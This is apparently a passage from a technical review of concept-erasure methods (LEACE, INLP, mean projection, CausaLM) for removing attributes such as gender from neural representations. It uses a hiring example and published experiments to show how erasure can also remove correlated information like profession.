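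LEACE's advantage on this test is smaller than it looks. P − 0.6G is positive for 80% of women and 20% of men, so guessing "woman" when it is positive and "man" otherwise is right 80% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this rule because the rule has a higher loss than a constant guess. P − 0.6G also takes a different value for each of the four combinations of gender and profession, so a nonlinear classifier can recover gender with certainty. No classifier can exceed 80% accuracy from (0, P), so the deletion thatVleaves (0, P) removed more information about gender even though it fails the linear test.

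In the X-ray experiment, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE also did no better than chance at detecting chest tubes. But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew the diagnosis and could use a nonlinear classifier ranked images with a tube above images without one 77.1% of the time.

A real representation has no coordinate labelled "gender", so the experimenter has to find the direction from data. The correlation with profession tilts the covariance from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6), an angle of about 31 degrees. The direction that a trained probe uses can also slant towards profession.

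If the experimenter fits LEACE on a sample in which equal shares of men and women are nurses, the covariance is (1, 0) and LEACE deletes only the first coordinate. Building such a sample requires profession labels, and it corrects only for the correlations the experimenter thought to balance.

### Correlation in the geometry of concept subspaces

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, treat the problem as a flaw in the usual definition of successful erasure. They assume that a concept in a language model has its own *subspace*, a set of directions that contains all the information about it. Under the usual definition, erasure succeeds if nothing outside the subspace carries information about the concept.

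They give an example in which this criterion selects the wrong subspace. Suppose a model stores a verb's identity on one axis and its grammatical number on the other, and that "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. The number axis is the right one to remove, but the verb's identity also reveals its number, so the remaining axis still carries 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing this to zero requires deleting both axes, which also deletes all information about which verb it is.

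Guerner and colleagues therefore measure information under an artificial distribution that breaks the correlation. They combine the part of one text's representation that lies inside the candidate subspace with the part of another's that lies outside it, choosing the two texts independently. In the hiring example, this pairs one applicant's G with another applicant's P. Profession then carries no information about gender, so deleting only the gender coordinate counts as complete erasure. Some of these combinations would never occur in practice, but they are needed only to define a measure under which the correct subspace scores best.

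Searching for the subspace that scores best on this measure would take too much computation, so Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find candidates and the measure to evaluate them. They tested versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 on English verb number, French grammatical gender and opinions about four aspects of restaurants. On average, erasure removed 64% of the information about the concept and preserved 83% of the other information about the next word. For English verb number, it removed almost none of this other information.

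Guerner and colleagues removed subspaces of only one dimension each, yet the information about the next word in them that was unrelated to the concept averaged 23% of the model's total. They take this as a sign that features of the concept correlate strongly with other features. They could not determine whether erasure fell short of 100% because correlations had interfered with LEACE or because the models encode some of these concepts nonlinearly.

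They also tried replacing the removed component with one taken from texts that have a chosen value of the concept. They tested this on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, so the true effect on a sentiment classifier was known. For a BERT classifier with five rating classes, replacement reduced the error in the direction of LEACE's estimated effects from 0.77 to 0.58, where 0 is a perfect match. The estimates of the effects' size improved less consistently.

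### What carries over to nonlinear removal

A nonlinear eraser aims to make the representation statistically independent of gender, so that no classifier can predict it. The minimum change of 0.6 for scorer 1 still applies, because its proof requires only that the new score be uncorrelated with G, and any score computed from a representation that is independent of G is also uncorrelated with G.

Full independence makes profession harder to recover than LEACE does. After LEACE, a threshold at zero still separates nurses from other applicants perfectly, because P − 0.6G always has the same sign as P. Under full independence, no classifier can do this. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier's decisions are independent of group, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.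 Here, the classifier must label the same share q of women and of men as nurses. Since 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, its error rate is at least |0.8 − q| for women and at least |q − 0.2| for men. These add up to at least 0.6, so it misclassifies at least 30% of all applicants. Refitting the head or using a more powerful one cannot lower this figure.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that, after perfect erasure, a representation can retain at most as much information as the original still provides once the concept is known. For the pair (G, P), this limit is 0.72 of the original 1.72 bits, which is less than the 1 bit that profession alone accounts for.

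Even an eraser that reaches this limit may keep the wrong information. For example, an eraser could output the product GP, which is +1 for female nurses and for men who are not nurses. GP is +1 for 80% of women and 80% of men, so it is independent of gender. GP and gender together determine profession, so the eraser has lost no information except gender. But GP alone is useless for finding nurses, because half of the applicants with GP = +1 are nurses and so are half of those with GP = −1.

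In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the concept. They prove that if the representation is fully independent and the reconstruction is perfect, the representation retains as much information as any function of the original that is independent of the concept. In the hiring example, GP meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the information to be preserved is independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when it is not, no method can fully preserve it and fully erase the concept. GP satisfies this assumption, but the hospital wants to keep profession, which does not satisfy it.

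When they varied the dependence gradually in a simulation, small departures from independence caused only small losses. On the biographies, their method gave a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting profession than the earlier methods they compared it with. Real biographies contain far more than two facts, so an eraser has more information to use than in the example. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trace this trade-off as erasure proceeds and find that it is more favourable in more capable models, whose representations keep concepts better separated. But better separation inside the model does not change the correlation between gender and profession in the data, so the minimum error set by that correlation remains.

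### Concepts that share directions for other reasons

Removing one concept can damage another even if the two are uncorrelated in the data, because the directions that represent them may overlap. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some of the directions must then overlap.

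Overlap alone need not cause damage. If a two-dimensional representation stores only gender and profession, and they are uncorrelated, LEACE can remove gender and leave profession intact even if their directions are not at right angles. The trouble starts when there are more concepts than dimensions. Suppose that the same two dimensions also store Q, which is +1 if an applicant speaks a second language and −1 otherwise, and that the three directions are 120 degrees apart. All three concepts are balanced and uncorrelated. A head that reads the representation along the profession direction then outputs

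P − 0.5G − 0.5Q.

Removing gender with LEACE or mean projection leaves one dimension for the other two concepts, and the same head now outputs

0.75P − 0.75Q.

The gender term is gone, as it should be, but the weight on profession has fallen by a quarter and the penalty for speaking a second language has grown by half. Balancing the sample would not help, because there is no correlation to eliminate.

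*Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives two reasons why features share dimensions. Some rarely or never occur in the same input, so the overlap seldom causes problems in normal use. Others are related in the data. An experimenter who checks only correlated concepts might miss the damage that removal does to features of the first kind.

Correlation in the data can also affect which directions overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. The networks arranged the words' directions by which words occur together, so that the overlap between words in the same text helped to reconstruct them. If a language model does the same with gender and profession, their correlation contributes to collateral removal in two ways, by tilting the covariance that the eraser uses and by bringing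 the stored directions closer together.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) write in *MANCE* that removing gender may damage information about profession because of both data correlation and superposition. They add that an experimenter usually doesn't know which other concepts are at risk, and so cannot simply set an eraser to preserve them.

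## Testing whether a removal took more than its target

Experimenters who cannot list the concepts at risk can still look for signs that a removal damaged something besides its target. They can compare the removal with other edits to the same representation. They can also apply it to a model that does not use the target concept, where any change in the output must be a side effect.

### The controls in amnesic probing

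When Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2020, they ran two controls. One controlled for the size of the edit. Deleting hundreds of directions might make a model worse regardless of what they encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. If that harmed the model as much as INLP did, they would have no evidence that the model used the property.

The other control tested whether the removal had also taken other information, by giving the model back the true value of the property. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 numbers to each edited representation, using a different set for each value of the property, and retrained the output layer to use them. If the model had lost only the property, its accuracy should then recover.

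BERT had to identify each word of a text from its final representation of that word. The task was easy because BERT had seen the words, and the intact model got about 94% right. The properties were grammatical, such as a word's dependency label (its role in the sentence, like subject or object).

| Property removed | Directions | Accuracy after INLP (%) | After random directions (%) | After INLP, labels given back (%) |
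| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities are important for BERT's word predictions, but that phrase boundaries are not, at least at this last stage.

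For dependency labels, however, giving the labels back raised accuracy only to 73.78%, compared with 94.12% for the intact model. The retrained layer received the true label, so the remaining 20-point gap must be due to other information that INLP removed. Elazar and colleagues drew the same conclusion and attributed the loss of other information partly to the large number of directions removed.

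A full recovery is harder to interpret. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.26%, higher than before the removal, because the control also gives the model labels it never had. When Elazar and colleagues attached the labels to the *intact* representation and retrained, accuracy improved by three to four points, so the fair baseline is 97% or 98%. Against that baseline, coarse part of speech still recovers fully, but fine-grained part of speech falls about five points short instead of one and a half.

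The labels can also make up for collateral damage, because they carry information about whatever correlates with them. In a second version of the experiment, BERT had to guess each word from context, with a marker in its place. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. In some sentences BERT's guess changed from "and" to "rotate", or from "of" to "say". English has few conjunctions, so the label "conjunction" leaves only a few candidates for the word. INLP may have removed much of the word's identity along with its part of speech, and the label would then restore much of both. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might make up for unrelated losses in this way.

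### A rerun with smaller removals

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the three properties whose data they could obtain. INLP needed 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine-grained part of speech and 240 for the coarse version. Mean projection and LEACE used only one per class, which made 41, 45 and 12. All three methods brought linear probes down to within a few points of always guessing the most common label, but they had very different effects on word accuracy:

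| Method | Dependency label (%) | Fine-grained part of speech (%) | Coarse part of speech (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |

Removing dependency labels lowers performance by 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE. Dependency labels also look like the most important of the three properties with INLP, whereas fine-grained part of speech looks most important with the other two methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise, and they say the runs they did repeat gave similar results.

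Mean projection and LEACE also did better than INLP on both controls. Deleting 12 to 45 random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.41 points, so the targeted removals clearly did more harm than random ones. When the labels were given back, accuracy reached 96.6% to 96.8% for every property, whereas after INLP it had reached only 87.06% for dependency labels and 92.23% for fine-grained part of speech.

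For those two properties, random directions did more damage than INLP in the rerun, leaving accuracies of 4.67% and 4.86%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the INLP results establish no causal link. But the comparison was uneven, because BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions. Deleting 779 random directions deletes all of it, and no removal could do much more damage than that. INLP's directions overlap far more. In the hidden-word version, removing 738 of them lowered the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions it spans) by only 425. The edited representations had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after removing 738 random directions. The second figure is close to the 0.20 (the square root of 30/768) expected if only 30 of the 768 dimensions were left. Experimenters who use this control should match the loss of rank instead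 of the number of directions.

### How a false verdict passes both controls

LEACE and mean projection passed both controls, but this doesn't establish that they removed little besides their target. Scorer 1 from the hiring example, which outputs profession P and ignores gender G, shows why.

Suppose the hospital's representation has 768 numbers, each with variance 1. Two of them are G and P, and the rest are unrelated to either. LEACE turns scorer 1's output into P − 0.6G, which changes it by 0.6 for every applicant. Deleting one random direction changes the output by only about 0.02 on average. The removal therefore looks about thirty times as harmful as the random control.

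Giving the gender labels back repairs the damage completely, because a retrained head can compute

(P − 0.6G) + 0.6G = P.

An auditor would wrongly conclude that scorer 1 relied on gender, and both controls would support that conclusion. If the representation encodes gender perfectly, this repair always works after LEACE, because a head that receives the gender label can add back whatever LEACE subtracted. In this example, it also works after mean projection.

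If the eraser had deleted both coordinates, the control would have shown it. The head would receive only each applicant's gender, and predicting "nurse" for every woman and "not a nurse" for every man would be right only 80% of the time. So the control detects the loss of information that the label cannot replace, which is what happened with INLP and dependency labels. It doesn't detect the loss of the part of profession that gender predicts, which is the part a removal takes *because* the two are correlated.

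### Checking other concepts by name

An experimenter who has labels for another concept can test directly whether it survived the removal. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores a removal on *completeness* (how fully it removes the target) and *selectivity* (how little it disturbs a probe for some other property). Selectivity is 1 if the other probe's predicted probabilities do not change and 0 if they change as much as possible. An intervention that does nothing would get a perfect selectivity score, so the overall score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low whenever either one is low. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

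Because this measure uses the other probe's probabilities instead of its accuracy, it can detect damage that accuracy misses. After LEACE, P − 0.6G still has the same sign as P, so a probe that checks only the sign classifies every nurse correctly. Suppose a logistic profession probe gave each nurse an 88% probability of being a nurse before the removal. Afterwards, the same probe gives 69% for female nurses and 96% for male nurses. Selectivity for profession is then about 0.81, which shows that the removal disturbed it.

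Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran a check of this kind on image models. Their images fell into 18 classes, each a different combination of layout, shape and outline style. They removed one of these features with a single round of INLP. Afterward, probes mostly failed to predict the removed feature but could still predict the other two, although accuracy on those two sometimes fell when the probes had been trained on fewer combinations.

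The removal passed this test but did not have the expected effect on the output. A classifier should have confused classes that differ only in the removed feature, but it still told them apart far more often than chance. With more rounds of INLP, accuracy fell for all the features, including those Lovering and Pavlick wanted to keep. They could not tell whether the problem was in the models' representations or in the removal.

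### When the output barely changes

One possible cause is that a single round of removal leaves the target in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, then deleted the one direction that a probe used. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe fitted to the edited representation was as accurate as the old one. This can happen when a representation stores the same value twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first number disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. Whether the model's output changes depends on which copy the model uses, but y remains in the representation either way.

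Jiang therefore ran INLP until probes did no better than chance, and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same dimension. In two pretrained models, INLP reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the random subspaces reduced it by less than 0.03. Jiang also recommends checking that the deleted direction carries more variance than a random one. In one of the pretrained models it did not, so the tiny effect of deleting it was uninformative.

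A target can also survive every linear probe. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In their data, the answer depends on exactly two features. One is how the two swapped terms are related (every dog is an animal, for instance). The other is whether the rest of the sentence allows a term to be replaced with a more general one ("some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark") or a more specific one ("no animals bark" implies "no dogs bark").

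A version of the RoBERTa language model answered 79.79% of the questions correctly. Removing either feature with INLP, or both together, changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Rozanova and colleagues then removed the answer itself. A probe's accuracy at reading the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.57 points. In another version of RoBERTa, the same removal lowered the model's accuracy by 16.53 points.

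Rozanova and colleagues attribute the small effects to the number of directions removed, since a property with two or three values takes up very few of a representation's many dimensions. The random control is also of little use here, because deleting so few random directions never does any harm. But the number of directions can't be the whole explanation. If the frozen classification head were linear, it would itself be a linear probe for the answer with 78% accuracy, yet the trained probes reached only 41%. The model must have been using the answer in a form that those probes missed, presumably because RoBERTa's standard classification head contains a nonlinear layer.

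As an alternative, they propose *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions that INLP would have deleted and measures how well the model performs with them. This gave results closer to what they expected. However, directions that encode both gender and part of profession would still encode both if the experimenter kept them instead of deleting them.

### Why a probe uses correlated features

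If a model does not use the concept, the experimenter knows in advance what result the test should give. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, applied removal methods to such "clean" classifiers. They also proved that probe-based methods can fail even under favourable conditions.

They assume that the representation is *disentangled*, with the concept's features in some coordinates and the task's features in others. They also assume that a linear probe could predict the concept perfectly from the concept's features alone, so using the other features can't improve its accuracy. Training maximises the probe's *margin*, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example.

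Their lemma states that the probe will still give weight to the task features if those features correctly sort the clean probe's hardest cases, the examples closest to its boundary. Tilting the boundary slightly towards the task features moves these cases away from it by an amount proportional to the angle. The tilt also weakens the probe's use of the concept's own features, but this moves the cases back by only an amount proportional to the angle squared. A small enough tilt therefore always increases the margin.

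Suppose the gender signal H varies in strength because some biographies contain more gendered wording than others. H is 2 or 1 for women and −2 or −1 for men, and profession P is still 1 or −1. Suppose also that among the people with a faint signal, all the women are nurses and none of the men are. A probe that uses only H classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that uses (2H + P)/√5 also classifies everyone correctly, but with a margin of 3/√5, or about 1.34. Max-margin training therefore produces the second probe, although including profession doesn't improve accuracy.

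In the original hiring example, everyone's gender signal is equally strong and a fifth of applicants break the pattern, so profession does not sort the hardest cases correctly. Kumar and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the concept takes up a single dimension. A fully trained max-margin probe would therefore use gender alone, and INLP would do better than LEACE because it would delete the right coordinate in its first round.

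### What INLP does to a clean classifier

With the tilted probe, the first round of INLP deletes the direction (2, 1), which changes Scorer 1's output from P to 0.8P − 0.4H. Before the removal, a male nurse and a female nurse with strong gender signals both scored 1. Now the man scores 1.6 and the woman 0.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing is general in nullspace projection and that later rounds cannot undo it. If the probe uses only task features, the first round damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Each further round that finds a new direction shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can destroy all of it. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would do so.

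To see whether this also happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues used four datasets:

- MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept is the presence of negation words such as "never";
- a Twitter dataset where the task is to detect whether a tweet mentions another user and the concept is the author's gender;
- a Twitter dataset where the task is to judge sentiment and the concept is the author's race, inferred from wording and location;
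- synthetic sentences where the task is to detect number words and the concept is the length of the sentence.

They trained each classifier only on examples with the same concept value, such as sentences without negation words or tweets by women, so it could not learn that the concept predicts the label. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP on data in which the concept and the task label agreed for a fraction κ of the examples, with κ ranging from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1. In the hiring example, κ is 0.8.

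On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as blind guessing, at every level of correlation above 0.5. On the Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, it eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, including 0.5, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger. In each case, an experimenter using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier had relied on the concept.

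The random control would probably not have prevented this error. On the real datasets, Kumar and colleagues ran fewer than 20 rounds, each deleting about one direction. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that deleting 45 random directions from a representation of the same size did almost no harm. The run at κ = 0.5 is a better control. On the three real datasets, it used the same classifier and number of rounds as the other runs but left accuracy largely intact, so the damage in those runs must come from the correlation.

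Stopping early does not help either. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at the seventh round. By then, changing only a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. Retraining the head after every round reduced the shift to about 10 points, but when κ was above 0.8, accuracy still fell by more than 20 points on the datasets Kumar and colleagues tried.

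The classifiers may not have been entirely clean. Training on sentences without negation words keeps a model from learning a shortcut based on them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be unaffected by them when they appear. A good contradiction classifier *should* respond to "never". On the synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues could test the classifier directly by changing the concept, so the result there doesn't depend on assuming that the classifier was clean.

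### The spuriousness score

For real text, where nobody can easily change just one concept, Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score*. It concentrates on the minority of examples that break the correlation. In the hiring example these are the male nurses and the women who are not nurses. If a classifier's accuracy on this group is A, and that of a clean classifier is A*, then

spuriousness score = |1 − A/A*|.

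If a classifier is right for 72% of the minority group and a clean one is right for 90%, the score is 0.2. The clean classifier is again trained on data with a single value of the concept. On the synthetic text, the score correlated with the direct measure at 0.83 for one level of label noise and 0.95 for another. This is encouraging, but the reported p-values imply only about six data points in each case.

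The spuriousness score is based on the assumption that a classifier that uses the concept will follow the correlation and so do badly on the minority group. After LEACE, a classifier can instead go against the correlation and do badly on the majority group. If the hospital again interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, scorer 1 classifies the whole minority group correctly after LEACE, so its spuriousness score is 0. But it now wrongly rejects the female nurses, who are in the majority group, and the hospital would have to check that group as well to notice.

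### Adversarial training

Kumar and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can favor an encoder that still uses the concept. In their setting, the encoder passes a single number to both the head and the probe. Suppose the profession signal P varies between 1 and 2 for nurses and between −1 and −2 for everyone else, gender G is always 1 or −1, and everyone with a weak profession signal fits the stereotype. The encoder should output P. If it outputs (2P + G)/√5 instead, every nurse still gets a positive number and everyone else a negative one, but the margin on the task rises from 1 to about 1.34.

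The probe in the theorem can use only the sign of this number, which is the same for both encoders. Its accuracy on gender is therefore also the same, so an experimenter cannot use that accuracy to tell the encoders apart. Under some further assumptions about the hardest cases, the encoder that uses gender also does better on the combined objective, so training moves towards it.

Kumar and colleagues tried a range of adversarial strengths and reported the one that removed the concept best. On MultiNLI, the adversarially trained classifiers had lower spuriousness scores than ordinary ones, but still well above zero. The other three datasets showed no significant reduction. When they started from a clean classifier on MultiNLI, adversarial training raised its score. The same happened on synthetic text with noisy labels. On that dataset, both kinds of training gave scores near zero when the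 labels had no noise, and stronger dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) reduced the dependence on length when they did. The failure isn't inevitable, but it is a reason for caution with CausaLM, which uses adversarial training to make a model forget a concept.

The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI also leveled off above 50%, at a level that rose with κ. Kumar and colleagues point out that even a perfect removal would leave it there, because the task features alone predict the concept for a share κ of the examples. But a failed removal could leave it at the same level.

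### Methods that train no probe

The theorems depend on assumptions that real models are unlikely to satisfy exactly. Few encoders keep concepts in separate coordinates, and the proofs hold the encoder's features fixed. Probes usually train on logistic loss, which reaches the max-margin solution only in the limit of infinite training. The experiments dropped these assumptions and still showed the predicted damage, though perhaps partly for another reason. On the real datasets, Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data. A logistic probe starting from zero weights first moves along the covariance with the concept, which is (1, 0.6) in the original hiring example, and only longer training corrects the tilt. A briefly trained probe can therefore remove part of profession even where the lemma does not apply.

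The lemma does not cover LEACE and mean projection, because they train no probe. Kumar and colleagues did not test them and only conjectured that other *probe-based* methods would fail in similar ways. But LEACE and mean projection use the same covariance that misleads the briefly trained probe, and they need no condition on the hardest cases. Both methods change Scorer 1, a clean classifier, because any removal that makes its score uncorrelated with gender must change it. They therefore still lead to the false conclusion that Scorer 1 relies on gender.

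The collapse to chance does not occur with LEACE, at least in this form. LEACE removes only one dimension for a two-valued concept, and the sign of scorer 1's output still separates nurses from other applicants.

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that any removal method does not turn a clean classifier into one that uses the concept. In the hiring example, no affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness can pass this check and still be useful, because every such eraser leaves scorer 1 with some multiple of P − 0.6G.

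Deleting only the gender coordinate does pass, but a gender probe still reaches 80% accuracy afterwards. Another eraser might leave the same 80% accuracy because it failed to remove gender itself. The experimenter needs to know each applicant's profession to tell the two cases apart.

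## Forgetting one concept while preserving another: the CausaLM design

An experimenter who knows which other concept a removal is likely to damage can try to protect it. CausaLM (Feder et al., 2021) trains an encoder to forget the target concept while keeping a correlated control concept. In the hiring example, the encoder would learn to hide an applicant's gender while still separating nurses from everyone else.

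### The procedure

The experimenter first draws a causal graph of how the texts came about. In the hiring example, gender and profession each have an arrow to the biography, and a link joins them because they are correlated. The graph is an assumption, and it shows which concepts need to be preserved when the target concept is removed. Here the target concept is gender, and the concept to preserve, called the control concept, is profession.

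The next step is to continue training BERT. BERT originally learned from two tasks, guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. CausaLM keeps both tasks and adds two classifiers on top of the encoder, one that predicts the control concept and one that predicts the target. The encoder minimises

L = L_words + L_next + L_control − λ L_target,

where each L is the average prediction error on one task and λ is the weight given to forgetting. Feder and colleagues set λ to 1.

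The minus sign applies only to the encoder, while the target classifier still learns to predict gender as accurately as possible. This is the kind of adversarial training that Elazar and Goldberg used, in which the encoder receives the classifier's gradient with its sign reversed (*gradient reversal*), here scaled by λ.

The experimenter then trains a classifier for the task on the new encoder. Most earlier work trained models to forget the concept and perform the task at the same time, and the two goals could conflict. The model under study is another classifier, trained for the same task on the original BERT.

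The experimenter then runs both classifiers on the same n test texts. If z_k(x) is the probability that the original classifier gives to class k for text x, and z′_k(x) is the probability from the new one, the estimated effect is

TReATE = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k |z_k(x_i) − z′_k(x_i)|.

TReATE stands for "textual representation-based average treatment effect". If the original classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a text, and the new one gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, that text contributes the sum of the absolute differences, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The maximum is 2. Because the estimate has no sign, an auditor would learn that gender affects the hospital model's predictions, but not which gender they favour.

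The paper's formal definition of TReATE differs slightly from this formula. The definition averages the probabilities over all texts before taking absolute values, so a rise for one applicant can cancel a fall for another. The formula that Feder and colleagues computed takes absolute values for each text before averaging, so its result is always at least as large, and any random disagreement between the two classifiers adds to it.

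### What the loss rewards in the hiring example

In principle the control task does what it should. Write R for the new representation and H(P|R) for the uncertainty about profession that remains once R is known, which is also the lowest error a profession classifier can reach. Leaving the two language tasks aside, the encoder minimises H(P|R) − λH(G|R). The uncertainty about gender can't exceed the uncertainty about profession plus whatever uncertainty about gender is left once profession is known:

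H(G|R) ≤ H(P|R) + H(G|P).

So if λ is at most 1, the loss cannot fall below −λH(G|P), and the encoder reaches that minimum by setting R = P. Discarding information about profession would raise the loss through the control task by at least as much as it could lower it through the target task. The ideal encoder therefore deletes only the gender coordinate, which LEACE cannot do in this example.

Without the control task, the best encoder would make R independent of gender, and the output of scorer 1, which is P, would have to change by at least 0.6 on average. When the control task is included, a classifier trained on R can still output P, so the estimated effect is correctly 0.

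CausaLM does less well on Scorer 2, which outputs P − 0.6G, because it refits the head. Suppose the training labels are this scorer's outputs. A new head that sees only P uses profession as a stand-in for gender, and its best prediction is P − 0.6 × 0.6P = 0.64P. This differs from the original score by 0.24 for the 80% of applicants whose gender and profession agree, and by 0.96 for the rest.

| Average change in score | Scorer 1: P | Scorer 2: P − 0.6G |
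| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer (half the direct effect) | 0 | 0.6 |
| LEACE with a frozen head | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ideal CausaLM | 0 | 0.38 |

I still consider this a large improvement on LEACE, since the auditor reaches the right verdict on both scorers. But real training may not find the ideal encoder. The hidden-word task rewards the encoder for keeping gender, because gender helps predict a hidden "she", and Kumar and colleagues proved that adversarial training can favour an encoder that still uses the target.

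The ideal also depends on the experimenter choosing the right control concept. If profession is a mediator and she does not preserve it, the estimate will include the effect that passes through profession. Feder and colleagues make the same point about clinical notes in which a patient's depression affects the doctor's recommendation.

### Texts with known effects

To check their estimates, Feder and colleagues needed texts for which they could measure the true effect. They generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, extending an older collection built to detect bias in sentiment systems. Each sentence describes a person, and the task is to classify its mood. The person's name indicates their gender and race.

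CausaLM makes two copies of every sentence, one with the gender swapped and one with the race swapped. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender copy changes "Sara" to "Dan" and "she" to "he", and the race copy changes "Sara" to "Nia". The true effect is the average difference between the original classifier's probabilities for a sentence and for its swapped copy, again summed over the classes as absolute values. Because the swap changes nothing else in the sentence, this is a direct effect.

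Template sentences are easy to memorise, so CausaLM adds ambiguous emotion words, phrases about places and family members, and 13 filler sentences. For each mood, three of the fillers appear more often, which gives the classifier something to learn besides emotion words. The paper acknowledges that the resulting English is still rather artificial.

In a second set of experiments, the task was to classify film and product reviews as positive or negative, and the target concept was adjectives. Software tagged and deleted the adjectives, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". To make the encoder forget adjectives, Feder and colleagues hid all of them along with an equal number of other words, and the target classifier's task was to identify which hidden words were adjectives. The control task was to label the non-adjectives by part of speech.

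Each experiment has a balanced, a gentle and an aggressive setting, which differ in how strongly the target concept correlates with the *label* the classifier learns to predict. The correlations are 0.001, 0.074 and 0.245 for gender, almost the same for race, and 0.056, 0.4 and 0.76 for adjectives. The settings are meant to produce classifiers that rely on the concept to different degrees.

### The reported estimates

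The table also includes INLP, which protects no control concept, and the observed gap, which is the difference in average prediction between texts with and without the concept (or between the two genders or races).

| Target and setting | True effect | CausaLM | INLP | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
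| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | – | 0.010 |
| Adjectives, gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | – | 0.094 |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | – | 0.126 |

CausaLM's estimates are within 0.04 of the true effect in every row. They also rise when the classifier relies more on the concept, most clearly for race, where the true effect grows about 25-fold. INLP's estimates for race barely change. CausaLM's relative errors are larger when the effect is small, and its estimate for race in the balanced setting is more than three times too high.

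The observed gap looks worse than it is because it takes absolute values after averaging, which lets changes in opposite directions cancel. The true effect counts the full size of every change.

Feder and colleagues also checked the encoder directly. After training, classifiers could predict gender and adjectives only slightly better than chance, and race and topics somewhat more accurately. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

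Forgetting the concept also made the classifiers more robust. When the training data linked gender to mood and the test data did not, accuracy was 92.4% with the original BERT and 97.1% with the CausaLM encoder. A BERT that had continued training on the same texts without the forgetting task reached 91.8%, so the extra training cannot explain the gain. These results are good evidence that the procedure removes something the classifier would otherwise have misused, but they don't establish whether it measures an effect correctly.

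### The missing correlation between target and control

The control task is meant to handle correlation between the target and control concepts, but none of the three settings varies that correlation. Feder and colleagues do not report it for gender and race, though their checks suggest it was weak. In the gender experiment, the encoder hid the target almost completely while preserving the control almost completely, which is possible only if the two concepts are nearly unrelated. In the hiring example, by contrast, gender can be guessed correctly from profession alone 80% of the time.

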